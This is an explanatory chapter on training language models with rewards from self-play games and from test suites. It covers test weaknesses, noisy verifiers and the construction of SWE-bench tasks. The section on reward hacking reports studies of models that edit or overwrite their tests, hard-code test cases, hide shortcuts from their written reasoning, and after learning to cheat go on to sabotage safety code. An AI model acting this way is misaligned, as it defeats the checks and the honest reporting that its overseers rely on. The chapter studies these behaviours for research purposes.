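The rules of chess provide all four things that training on programs needs: starting situations, a stated goal, a check and new tasks. Every legal move creates a new position, which is the starting situation for the next decision. The definition of checkmate sets the goal, and a computer can apply it to score the game.

In a game with fixed rules, the task statement and the check cannot disagree, because winning under the rules is the whole goal. A chess player who delivers checkmate has won, however strange the moves look. By contrast, a program that only sorts a list may pass a test for removing duplicates without doing what the user wanted.

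Self-play also keeps the games at the right difficulty, because the opponent improves along with the learner. In AlphaGo Zero, the best version so far generated the training games until a new version won more than 55% of its games against it. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played against its latest network.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect while training language models on simple text games. At three points in training, a model that learned by playing itself won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier. Another model, trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, won no games against it at step 16 and 62.5% at step 384. A model that loses every game has no successes to learn from, and one that keeps beating the same opponent may be learning only that opponent's weaknesses.

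Theory also supports self-play in games where two players have exactly opposed interests. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound self-play methods converge to a minimax equilibrium in such games. In a balanced game, a player who follows the equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. The model can therefore learn to play well against people without playing against them during training.

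### What people still decide

People choose the game and settle details that the ordinary rules leave open. Silver and colleagues capped the length of chess and shogi games and counted any game that reached the cap as a draw. A player who is winning too slowly therefore gets 0, so the network learns a slightly different game from the one in the rule book. They used a standard set of computer rules to score Go games that reached the cap.

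The designers also had to decide how to score a draw. AlphaGo Zero maximised the probability of winning, which was enough under the assumption that every game of Go has a winner. AlphaZero maximised the expected result, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so a certain draw was worth the same as an even chance of winning or losing. If a draw counted as −0.5, the network would learn to prefer the even chance.

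Such choices resemble those an author of programming tasks makes, but they take far less work per task. Someone decides once how to score a drawn chess game, and the decision holds for all 44 million games. A decision about which copy of a repeated number to keep may apply to only one programming task.

### Diplomacy and human conventions

Self-play becomes less reliable when success depends on cooperating with people. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. Players reveal their orders simultaneously. One player's unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must coordinate through their moves.

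In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. They first tested it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Over 26 games against top human players, DORA's average score was 87%, or 78% after adjusting to reduce the effect of chance. Even in this smaller game, DORA did not reach the unbeatable strategy that the theory describes. An agent trained specifically to exploit DORA won 85.8% of games against it.

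In the seven-player game, equally strong players would each average one seventh of the score, or 14.3%. A single DORA agent scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent based on human games. A single SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA. When the developers trained DORA again from a different random start, a single copy of each version did badly against six copies of the other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%.

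DORA had evidently learned to play well with copies of itself. Suppose two allies can capture a province if one attacks and the other supports. It may not matter which one attacks, as long as they agree. A group of agents can settle on either arrangement, and an agent from a group with the opposite habit will send the wrong order when it plays with them. The rules are the same for both groups and do not determine which habit is right.

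To make an agent that suits human players, the 2022 project added human data to self-play. Its agent, Diplodocus, models each player as maximising

expected score − λ · D_KL(π ‖ τ)

where π is the player's strategy and τ is a model trained to imitate human players. This is the same kind of penalty that keeps a language model close to a reference model, but here the reference contains human conventions. A large λ describes a player who follows them closely. Diplodocus assumes that the others may have high or low values of λ, and plays with a low value itself.

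Bakhtin and colleagues tested their agents in 200 games with 62 people, with one agent and six humans in each game. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, one version of Diplodocus ranked first, with an average score of 27%, and DORA ranked 32nd, with 13%. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, but its lead over DORA is much clearer.

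The choice of scoring system also matters more in Diplomacy than in chess. Suppose a game ends in a draw with three survivors, who hold 17, 15 and 2 centres. Under one common system, each gets an equal 33% share of the win. Under the system used in both projects, each player's share is proportional to the square of their number of centres, so they get 56%, 43% and under 1%. The weakest player should fight for a draw under the first system but has little reason to under the second.

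A program has to suit people who already have expectations about names, formats and default behaviour. As in seven-player Diplomacy, a model cannot discover such expectations by playing against itself.

### Training language models on games

Even forty-four million games of chess give a model practice only at chess. A developer who wants a better reasoning model needs to know whether skill at a game carries over to other tasks, and three recent projects have tested this with language models.

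Liu and colleagues used three games: tic-tac-toe, a tiny form of poker, and a negotiation game in which players trade resources. One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. Because one side often has an advantage, the developers keep a separate baseline b for each game and role, and update it after each result R:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R, with advantage A = R − b

If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4, a win in that role has an advantage of +0.6. The second player averages −0.4, so a win there has an advantage of +1.4. Without a separate baseline for each role, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

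Training on three games for 400 steps raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the score only to 39.7%. Training on the poker game alone raised it to 43.4%, so the other two games added about one point.

Models with more prior training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose from 60.4% to 61.8%. Some of the larger gain on Qwen3-4B-Base may therefore come from teaching a base model to use abilities it already had, as Yue and colleagues argue for reinforcement learning in general.

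Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learns reusable ways of thinking from the games. They had GPT-4.1 classify the model's reasoning late in training. By that classification, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics solutions. These figures fit the explanation, but they do not show that the model learned these habits from the games.

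### Generating the games themselves

If three games are too few, a language model can write more. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) turned each of the three SPIRAL games into a template. Fixed code in the template assigns rewards and hides private information. One language model writes the rules of a new game in ordinary language, and another writes the code for legal moves and winning conditions. The project admitted 26 new games from 80 proposals. The collection has 336 versions, including the original three games and all variants, but 173 of these change only how the game appears as text.

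Unlike with chess, the code of a new game can differ from its written rules. Li and colleagues therefore had a model from a different family write a second version of the code from the same rules, and rejected the game if the two versions ever gave different results in test play. They tested their checks by planting 30 faults in the original games, and the checks caught all of them. When the fault made the loser win, only the comparison with the second version caught it. Such a game still ends properly with one winner and one loser, so detecting the fault requires an independent way to determine who should have won.

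They also compared ten admitted games by hand with their written rules. Eight matched exactly. One ended the game when a player had no legal move, a case the rules had left open. Another rounded its scores, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases. Small deviations like these do little harm in training, because nobody needed that particular game, but they could do more harm in a program that somebody intends to use.

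Li and colleagues first trained each model to imitate a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing these games. They compared this with imitation of the same larger model on the SPIRAL games and on ordinary reasoning problems, with the same amount of text. They then continued with self-play. The scores are averages over 13 benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of positions and objects:

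| Model | Before training | Ordinary problems | SPIRAL games | GameSmith games | GameSmith games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, whatever the subject. Training on ordinary problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 15.3 points, and training on the new games raised it by 17.0. The reasoning is essential, since removing it from the game examples lowered the score to 28.8. The last column includes an extra stage of training that the model trained on ordinary problems did not get, so the full difference cannot be attributed to the games.

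The new games helped three of the four models more than ordinary problems did, even though those problems came with human-checked answers and 43% were competition mathematics. The exception was Mistral-Nemo, which ordinary problems helped far more than games did. In mathematics alone, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.7 after training on the new games and 40.6 after training on the ordinary problems. Li and colleagues attribute part of the new games' advantage over the SPIRAL games to the arithmetic in their scoring rules.

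The project also tested whether training benefits from more play or from more games. With all 29 families of games, the average score rose from 57.0 to 62.3 as the number of recorded playthroughs grew to about 1,000, and then stayed flat. With the number of playthroughs held constant, going from 4 families to 23 raised the score from 59.1 to 63.5. Games may provide unlimited playthroughs, but adding more soon stops improving performance on other tasks unless people or models keep inventing different games.

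With hundreds of variants, self-play visits each one only a few times, so a separate running average for each has little data behind it. Li and colleagues instead use the baseline

b = (K · ȳ + κ · m) / (K + κ)

where ȳ is the average result of K other plays of the same game from the same side, and m is a prediction based on the game's rules and size and on earlier results. In their main runs, they play each game five times per batch, so K = 4, and they set κ = 4. If the four other plays average +0.5 and the prediction is −0.1, the baseline is +0.2. They also subtract an estimate of how good the current position is. With this method, self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 62.5 to 64.9. With SPIRAL's baseline, it reached only 62.7.

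### Learning from a game program's search

In a September 2026 paper, Molfetta and colleagues used self-play to train AlphaZero-family programs on four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello, and then turned the programs' searches into lessons for a language model. For each position, they recorded the program's chosen move, a plausible alternative and the likely replies, replayed these under the rules, and wrote the results out as an explanation.

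The language model then answers questions about the positions without the explanations. A frozen copy of the model, which is given the explanations, assigns probabilities to each next token of the answer, and training moves the language model towards these probabilities. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, and its win rate on 15 unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%.

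A simpler control reached almost the same result in mathematics. It used the same training method, but the moves and explanations came from a program that followed a few fixed rules and did no search. This version scored 33.9, so the compute-intensive search accounts for 2.7 of the 12.5 points gained. Other models again gained little or nothing. Qwen3-8B rose from 48.3 to 51.4 without extended reasoning and from 74.9 to 75.0 with it, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.5 to 19.2.

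Variety also helped in a separate comparison, in which Molfetta and colleagues trained on five games and nine rule variations of each, for a total of 50 environments. The mathematics score reached 39.2, compared with 36.6 for their main set of games.

None of the three projects includes a programming benchmark in its main results, and all of them trained small models, the largest with about 12 billion parameters. Better reasoning would plausibly help a model write code, but the size of that effect is unknown.

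## Writing the tests, and what training does with their errors

A test suite covers only the inputs that somebody put in it, whereas the rules of chess settle the result of every possible game. Training against the suite therefore also rewards wrong programs that happen to handle those inputs correctly. The damage depends on how often wrong programs pass, and even more on whether the model can learn to write programs that do.

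### Three tests that two wrong programs pass

Suppose someone writes the duplicates task and wants the program to keep the first copy of each number, in the original order. Their three tests are in the first three rows of this table. Two wrong programs pass all three tests. One sorts the distinct numbers from largest to smallest, and the other removes later copies of only the first number in the list.

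| Input | Required output | Distinct numbers, largest first | Only the first number's copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 3] | [3, 1] | [3, 1] | [3, 1] |
| [2, 2, 2] | [2] | [2] | [2] |
| [5, 4] | [5, 4] | [5, 4] | [5, 4] |
| [1, 2] | [1, 2] | [2, 1] | [1, 2] |
| [1, 3, 3] | [1, 3] | [3, 1] | [1, 3, 3] |

Adding the fourth row as a test would catch the sorting program but not the other one. Adding the fifth would catch both.

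No finite set of tests can rule out every wrong program when there are infinitely many possible input lists. A program could store the expected outputs for the tested lists and return an empty list for all others. It would pass every test and fail on nearly every other list. Testing every input works only for very small problems, such as a function of two yes-or-no values, which has four possible inputs. Otherwise, only a proof can cover every input.

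Tests are still useful, because most wrong programs aren't built to pass them. If a program fails on a fraction f of inputs, it passes n randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − f)^n. Random tests therefore usually miss rare mistakes. A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 100 random tests 37% of the time, and one that fails on 0.01% of inputs passes them 99% of the time.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from competitive programming. The task is to add up the path lengths from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path separately, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the tree's depth. Randomly generated trees are shallow, so the program finishes in time. It becomes far too slow when the tree is one long chain, but a random generator will practically never produce a large chain, so somebody has to think of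 the mistake before they can write a test that catches it.

### How many of the rewarded programs are wrong

The same test suite can do little harm on an easy task and a lot on a hard one. Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, a the false accept rate and b the false reject rate. Wrong attempts that pass make up a(1 − p) of all attempts, and correct attempts that pass make up (1 − b)p. The share of rewarded programs that are wrong is therefore

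a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + (1 − b)p]

Suppose the tests pass 10% of wrong programs (a = 0.1) and fail 20% of correct ones (b = 0.2). On a hard task where 10% of attempts are correct (p = 0.1), 1,000 attempts produce 900 wrong programs, of which 90 pass, and 100 correct ones, of which 80 pass. So 90 of the 170 rewarded programs, or 53%, are wrong. On an easier task with p = 0.8, 20 wrong programs and 640 correct ones pass, so only 3% of the rewarded programs are wrong.

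On the hard task, cutting the false accept rate to 0.01 lowers the share of rewarded programs that are wrong from 53% to 10%, while removing every false reject lowers it only to 47%. If the model can't solve a task at all, every rewarded program is wrong, however low the false accept rate is. This is awkward for developers because they need harder tasks as the model improves.

He and colleagues had several models write programs for 1,253 competition problems, and compared the verdicts of different test sets with those of the official tests or judging systems. The table gives the percentage of accepted programs that were correct, for the tests in the TACO collection and for the new HardTests set. Qwen 7B is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

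| Difficulty | Qwen 7B, TACO | Qwen 7B, HardTests | GPT-4o, TACO | GPT-4o, HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4 | 95.2 | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 76.0 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 70.8 | 90.9 | 94.1 |
| 4 and above | 17.8 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 82.4 |

On the hardest problems, 82% of the small model's programs that passed TACO's tests were wrong, compared with 37% of GPT-4o's. The formula predicts a gap in this direction because GPT-4o solves more of the problems. The false accept rate probably differs between the models too. He and colleagues suggest that weaker programmers write more programs that have the right logic but run too slowly, which small test inputs don't reveal.

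### Extra tests, from AlphaCode to SWE-ABS

Competition sites rarely publish all their tests, so developers have long had to make their own. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode project produced extra tests for its CodeContests collection by altering existing inputs. Gehring and colleagues later used the collection for RLEF. A paper by He and colleagues reports that 46% of the programs that pass the CodeContests tests have the right logic but are too slow to pass the human-written tests.

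In 2023, the EvalPlus project expanded the tests of HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks, by a factor of 80. Gupta and Joshi report that pass@k scores fell by as much as 28.9%. They also cite EvalPlus's finding that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong. Extra tests commonly take their expected outputs from a reference solution, so an error in the solution can make the tests wrong too.

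The same problem affects the much larger tasks used to compare coding agents. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on problem reports. The developers who fixed each problem wrote its tests to confirm their own fix, not to tell every correct change from every wrong one. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, ICML 2026) strengthened these tests and applied them to 11,041 changes that had passed the originals, all from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

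In one task, a database client had to pass a password through an environment variable, which accepts only strings. The project's developers converted the password to a string, but their test used a password that was already a string, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The strengthened test used non-string passwords, and those patches failed.

A stricter test suite may also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 tasks whose tests required details of the developers' own fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the main results. Without the new tests for those 53 tasks, the others still reject 1,683 patches, or about 15%. Some of the remaining decisions are debatable too. The password task, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, asked only for a new way of passing the password. Running the code could not have settled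 whether handling passwords of other types was part of the job, so somebody had to decide that it was. I think this decision was reasonable, since the program would otherwise crash.

Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. In their conference slides, Yu and colleagues report that the new tests caught at least one wrong patch in 97 of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of which the top agent had solved only 45.89%.

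### Coverage, mutants and flawed solutions

One way to improve a test suite is to raise its line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. SWE-ABS finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, and has GPT-5 write tests for those that no existing test runs.

Tests with high coverage can still fail to detect a mistake. For example, the test [3, 1, 3] runs every line of the program that removes only later copies of the first number, because the program has to both keep a number and remove one. The output is also correct. The mistake shows only when the list repeats a number other than the first, as in [1, 3, 3].

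Mutation testing measures this weakness directly. It makes small changes to a correct program and counts how many of the changed versions, called mutants, the tests reject:

mutation score = mutants rejected / all mutants

If two of ten mutants pass, the author has two specific mistakes to write tests for. SWE-ABS uses a language model to write mutants that look plausible and pass the existing tests, then writes further tests to reject them. This step made much more difference than coverage did:

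| Tests used | Tasks with a newly rejected patch, out of 500 | Average fall in agents' scores (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First set of generated tests | 190 | 10.34 |
| With added coverage | 198 | 11.30 |
| With added coverage and mutants | 251 | 14.56 |

Some mutants are still correct programs, and a test that rejects them is too strict. SWE-ABS has three language models vote on whether each mutant behaves the same as the original. If the vote is yes and the tests reject the mutant, SWE-ABS relaxes the tests.

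Running every mutant against every test is slow. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a new test and predict whether it will run, increase coverage or catch more mutants. Its average F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.69 out of 1. This may be good enough to discard unpromising tests early, but a reward based on the model's predictions would contain many errors.

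He and colleagues start from flawed solutions instead of small changes. They ask a language model to describe wrong or slow approaches to a problem, then write a program that generates inputs on which these approaches fail. For the small Qwen model's programs, tests written directly by a language model had an average precision (the share of accepted programs that are correct) of 42.4%. Adding tests from input-generating programs raised this to 64.7%, and adding tests aimed at flawed solutions raised it to 79.2%. The share of correct programs that passed fell only slightly, from 92.3% to 91.7%.

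*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) also starts from faulty programs. It groups tests by which of these programs they catch, so that the final suite catches different mistakes rather than the same one repeatedly.

These methods automate choosing test inputs much more than determining the expected outputs. He et al. took the expected outputs from up to eight human-written solutions per problem, and kept a test only if at least two solutions largely agreed on the output. They had to leave out problems without a human-written solution. For about a quarter of the problems in their dataset, comparing text wasn't enough to judge an output, for example because the order of the results didn't matter. They had a language model write a comparison program for each of these problems.

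Added tests can also reject correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a problem where new tests cut the false accept rate from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also cut the share of supposedly correct solutions that passed from 100% to 80.52%. If the original labels were right and 10% of a model's attempts are correct, then by the formula, the share of rewarded programs that are wrong falls from 65% to 25%. That improvement would be worth losing some correct solutions. For another problem, however, the new tests included inputs so large that most correct solutions ran out of time. Inspecting a few of these cases by hand showed that both the old labels and the new tests were sometimes wrong.

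### Training a model to write tests

Test writing can itself be a reinforcement learning task. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to write tests for programs that were known to be correct. The model first gets +1 or −1 depending on whether its output has the required form. If the form is right, the system runs the tests and adds a second reward:

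- −2 if the tests crash
- −1.5 if the tests reject the correct program
- the share of the program's branches that the tests run, if the correct program passes

A branch is one of the paths that code can take at a decision, such as "if the number is new". With a reward proportional to coverage, the model mostly tested ordinary cases. Shi and colleagues therefore replaced the coverage c with

(e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1)

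With α = 3, for example, going from no coverage to 50% raises the reward by 0.18, while going from 90% to 100% raises it by 0.27. This strengthens the incentive to cover the last few branches, which often handle unusual inputs. The final version also gives larger rewards for tests of more complex programs.

On one benchmark, the trained model's tests had a 17.55% higher pass rate than GPT-4o-mini's and slightly better coverage. GPT-4o-mini is now a weak comparison, but the trained model is small and takes little compute to run, which matters when training needs tests for thousands of tasks.

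*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) says that the reference solution must pass a useful test suite and plausible wrong programs must fail it. CVeDRL rewards the first property directly but the second only through coverage, so a test that runs every branch but checks very little can still score well. The method also needs a correct program for every training task, so somebody must already have decided what the task requires.

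### When code and tests grade each other

If no correct program is available, a model can write both programs and tests and use each to judge the other. *CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this when the model answers a question, without changing its parameters. The system runs every program on every test and records the results in a table. It assumes a program is more likely to be correct if it passes many tests, and a test is more likely to be correct if many programs pass it.

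To write a test, the model chooses an input and works out the answer several times. The system keeps the test only if most of the answers agree. It then improves the programs and tests in rounds:

1. It replaces programs that fail every test.
2. Among the tests that some but not all programs pass, it replaces the one with the fewest passes.
3. It picks the test that the most programs pass, short of all of them, and has the model rewrite the programs that fail it.
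4. It replaces tests that every program passes or every program fails.

If several programs are still tied for the top score at the end, the system runs them on new inputs and picks one from the largest group whose outputs match. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average share of problems solved by the selected program rose from 22.1% to 33.2%, and the share of correct tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3%.

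The method relies on correct programs agreeing with each other while wrong ones fail in different ways. This is plausible for slips, but less so for misunderstandings, because the same model wrote all the programs and tests. Suppose it usually interprets "remove the duplicates" as "drop every number that occurs more than once". Eight of its ten programs return [1] for [3, 1, 3], and four of its five tests require this behavior. The other two programs keep the first copy of each number, as the user wanted, and the remaining test checks for that.

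Each of the eight wrong programs passes four tests, and each correct program passes one. Only two programs pass the correct test, so step 2 replaces it. In step 3, the model rewrites the two correct programs to pass one of the wrong tests. The procedure may end with all the programs and tests agreeing on the wrong reading.

Hu and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They note that a test every program fails may reveal a mistake all the programs share, and they keep such tests in the first step. But step 4 replaces them if no program has passed them by then. More samples from the same model wouldn't solve the problem, because they would mostly repeat the misunderstanding. Only outside information, such as a single example the user has confirmed, could show which reading is right.

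### What weaker tests do to the trained model

Few studies have changed only the tests and then measured the trained model. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own. They then tested it on 105 new problems:

| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| With TACO's tests | 37.0 | 57.1 |
| With HardTests | 39.4 | 64.8 |

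Training with the weaker tests left the model slightly worse than before at solving a problem on the first attempt. The pass@1 difference between the two test sets is only 2.5 points on 105 problems, which is weak evidence. The pass@10 difference is larger.

Zhang (2026) ran a more careful comparison in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, fixing the design and main hypotheses in advance, and found almost no effect. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short tasks from MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a set with about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang did five training runs of 400 steps with each set of tests.

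The weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but on new tasks the model trained with strong tests was only 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Both trained models did better than the untrained model, so the small gap isn't due to training failing altogether.

Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. About 48% were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

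The model was already writing the same kinds of wrong program before training. Their share of the rewarded programs didn't grow over 400 steps, or over 800 steps in two other small models. GRPO helps explain this, because it gives correct programs and false accepts in the same group the same advantage, so it doesn't favour the wrong ones. The exception is a group where every program that passes is wrong, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, depending on the model.

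The two studies used problems of different difficulty, which may explain part of their disagreement. MBPP tasks are short exercises, while on the hardest competition problems in TACO, most of the programs that pass the tests are wrong. Both studies used small models, and neither provides much evidence about training at the scale of current frontier models.

Zhang's work also suggests a way to find bad test suites before training that takes little compute. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how many of the programs that passed the weak tests failed the strong ones. This measure predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would have removed about half of the false accepts.

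### Random errors and errors a model can learn

A check that errs at random still gives correct programs more reward on average, as long as it doesn't err too often. A correct program's average reward is 1 − b and a wrong program's is a, so the difference is

J = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J is 0.7. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that learning slows as J falls, stops when J is zero and goes in the wrong direction when J is negative. The paper tested this by flipping verdicts at random while training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the final score at J = 0.3 was 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 without errors. False accepts lowered the score more at the same J, so J alone doesn't predict the final score.

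In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed the test results for a whole group of programs at once with probability q, which turns every advantage A in the group into −A. The average advantage is then (1 − 2q)A, so at q = 0.2 the update on average keeps the right direction at 60% of its size. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on MBPP stayed within one point of error-free training at the tested rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

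Random errors are a poor model of a weak test suite, because a real suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a task came up, and acknowledge that this leaves out persistent blind spots.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied checker errors that follow a pattern. They used arithmetic problems, where the right answer is always available for comparison, and built faults into the checker. In one experiment, it accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin its answers with this word but still did mostly correct arithmetic. Once nearly every attempt earned the reward, the rewards within each group became uniform and learning stopped. Gupta and Joshi give a final accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was faultless.

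When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up result. The trigger word came with a way of answering that made correct arithmetic less likely, and training reinforced both. Measuring the checker's error rate at the start of training would not have revealed the difference, because accuracy can collapse even when false accepts are very rare at first.

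False rejects that followed a pattern did less harm. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually caught up. In an extreme case that Gupta and Joshi mention, the checker rejected correct answers in English, and the model switched to Chinese.

This may be why Zhang's false accepts stayed harmless. They were different mistakes on different tasks, and even the 55 wrong programs from the largest source were all distinct. There was no single habit, like using the trigger words, that would earn the reward everywhere. A method of fooling the grader itself, however, could work on almost any task.

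### Reward hacking

A coding agent that hacks its reward might, for example, change the tests or write a program that handles them as special cases. Models may also do this in ordinary use, when a user gives them tests to pass.

Such shortcuts are usually hard to distinguish automatically from honest solutions. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, solved this by making tests that contradict the task statement. In one version they changed a single expected output, and in another they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the statement and to stop if they found a faulty test, so every pass involved a shortcut. For tasks from SWE-bench, they also checked that neither the original solution nor the unchanged project passed the altered tests.

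GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one changed output, and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of shorter, single-file problems with one changed output. GPT-5 is from 2025, and the rates for current models may be very different.

The conditions of the task had a large effect:

- On the short problems with contradictory tests, the wording of the instructions moved GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. The looser wording didn't tell the model what to do about a faulty test.
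- On SWE-bench tasks, letting the model end the task by reporting a problem lowered its rate from 54% to 9%.
- Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.
- Making the tests read-only preserved performance on ordinary tasks and prevented changes to the tests, but not other shortcuts.

ImpossibleBench measures what models do after training. If a task like this got into the training set by accident, its faulty test would reject every correct program, so b would be 1 and, by the formula, 100% of the rewarded programs would be wrong. A model that followed the statement would get no reward, so training could reinforce only shortcuts.

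A model has to find a shortcut before training can reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models could overwrite the code that tested them. Two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. In a second group, six models first imitated another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which did this. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Filtering the examples by whether they solved the task, rather than whether they earned the reward, removed the effect.

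In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat in training affects a model's other behaviour. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from the company's real training. The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. It hid its aims from its developers, cooperated with people who had harmful plans and attempted to sabotage code for safety research. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

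The wider effects largely disappeared when the training instructions presented the shortcuts as acceptable, even though the model still used them. This suggests that the harm came from the model learning to do something it treated as forbidden. Zhang points out that ordinary false accepts don't involve this, since the model has made an honest attempt and the tests have missed the mistake. The Anthropic result may therefore not apply to false accepts, although Zhang didn't test this.

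Penalising shortcuts depends on detecting them. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and may openly discuss a shortcut there. Google's October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the number of visible shortcuts no longer reliably indicated the total.

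A simple explanation is that the policy gradient makes all the text before the penalty less likely, including the sentences that mention the shortcut. An attempt that takes the same shortcut without mentioning it avoids the penalty and still earns the reward for passing the tests. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Developers can instead repair the grader so the shortcut no longer earns a reward, whether or not the model mentions it. Gupta and Joshi report a case where this cut the exploit rate of tool-using agents from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing their task success.

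## Taking problem statements from human work, and what audits found

A model in training receives the problem statement but not the hidden tests, so a test is fair only if the statement specifies what the test requires. Developers need thousands of these statements and take most of them from work people did for other reasons, in programming contests and software projects. They also pay experts to write new tasks.

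### Contests, project histories and commissioned tasks

Contest problems need the least adaptation. The organisers write them for strangers and mark the answers automatically, so a statement usually gives the exact form of the input and output. The APPS collection has 10,000 self-contained coding problems, half of them for training. But working programmers usually change an existing project rather than write a standalone program, as contestants do. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* that such projects can have thousands of files and millions of lines of code.

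Project histories supply tasks on that scale. On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code, and the maintainers merge it if they accept it. A merged pull request that fixes a reported problem and adds tests provides everything a task needs. The old code is the starting point, the issue is the problem statement, and the new tests are the check. The developer's fix also shows that the task can be solved.

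Experts can instead write a task from scratch, with a statement and tests intended for a model. This costs far more per task.

### How SWE-bench turns an issue into a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, set out the procedure that most later projects adapted. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and processed them automatically, except for some manual work on installing the projects:

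1. Keep a pull request if the maintainers merged it, it resolves an issue and it changes a test file. A program finds the issue by looking for phrases such as "fixes #24", and recognises test files by words like "test" in their names. This left 11,407 candidates.
2. Split the changes in two. Changes to test files become the hidden tests, and everything else becomes the reference solution.
3. Join the titles and descriptions of all the linked issues to form the problem statement.
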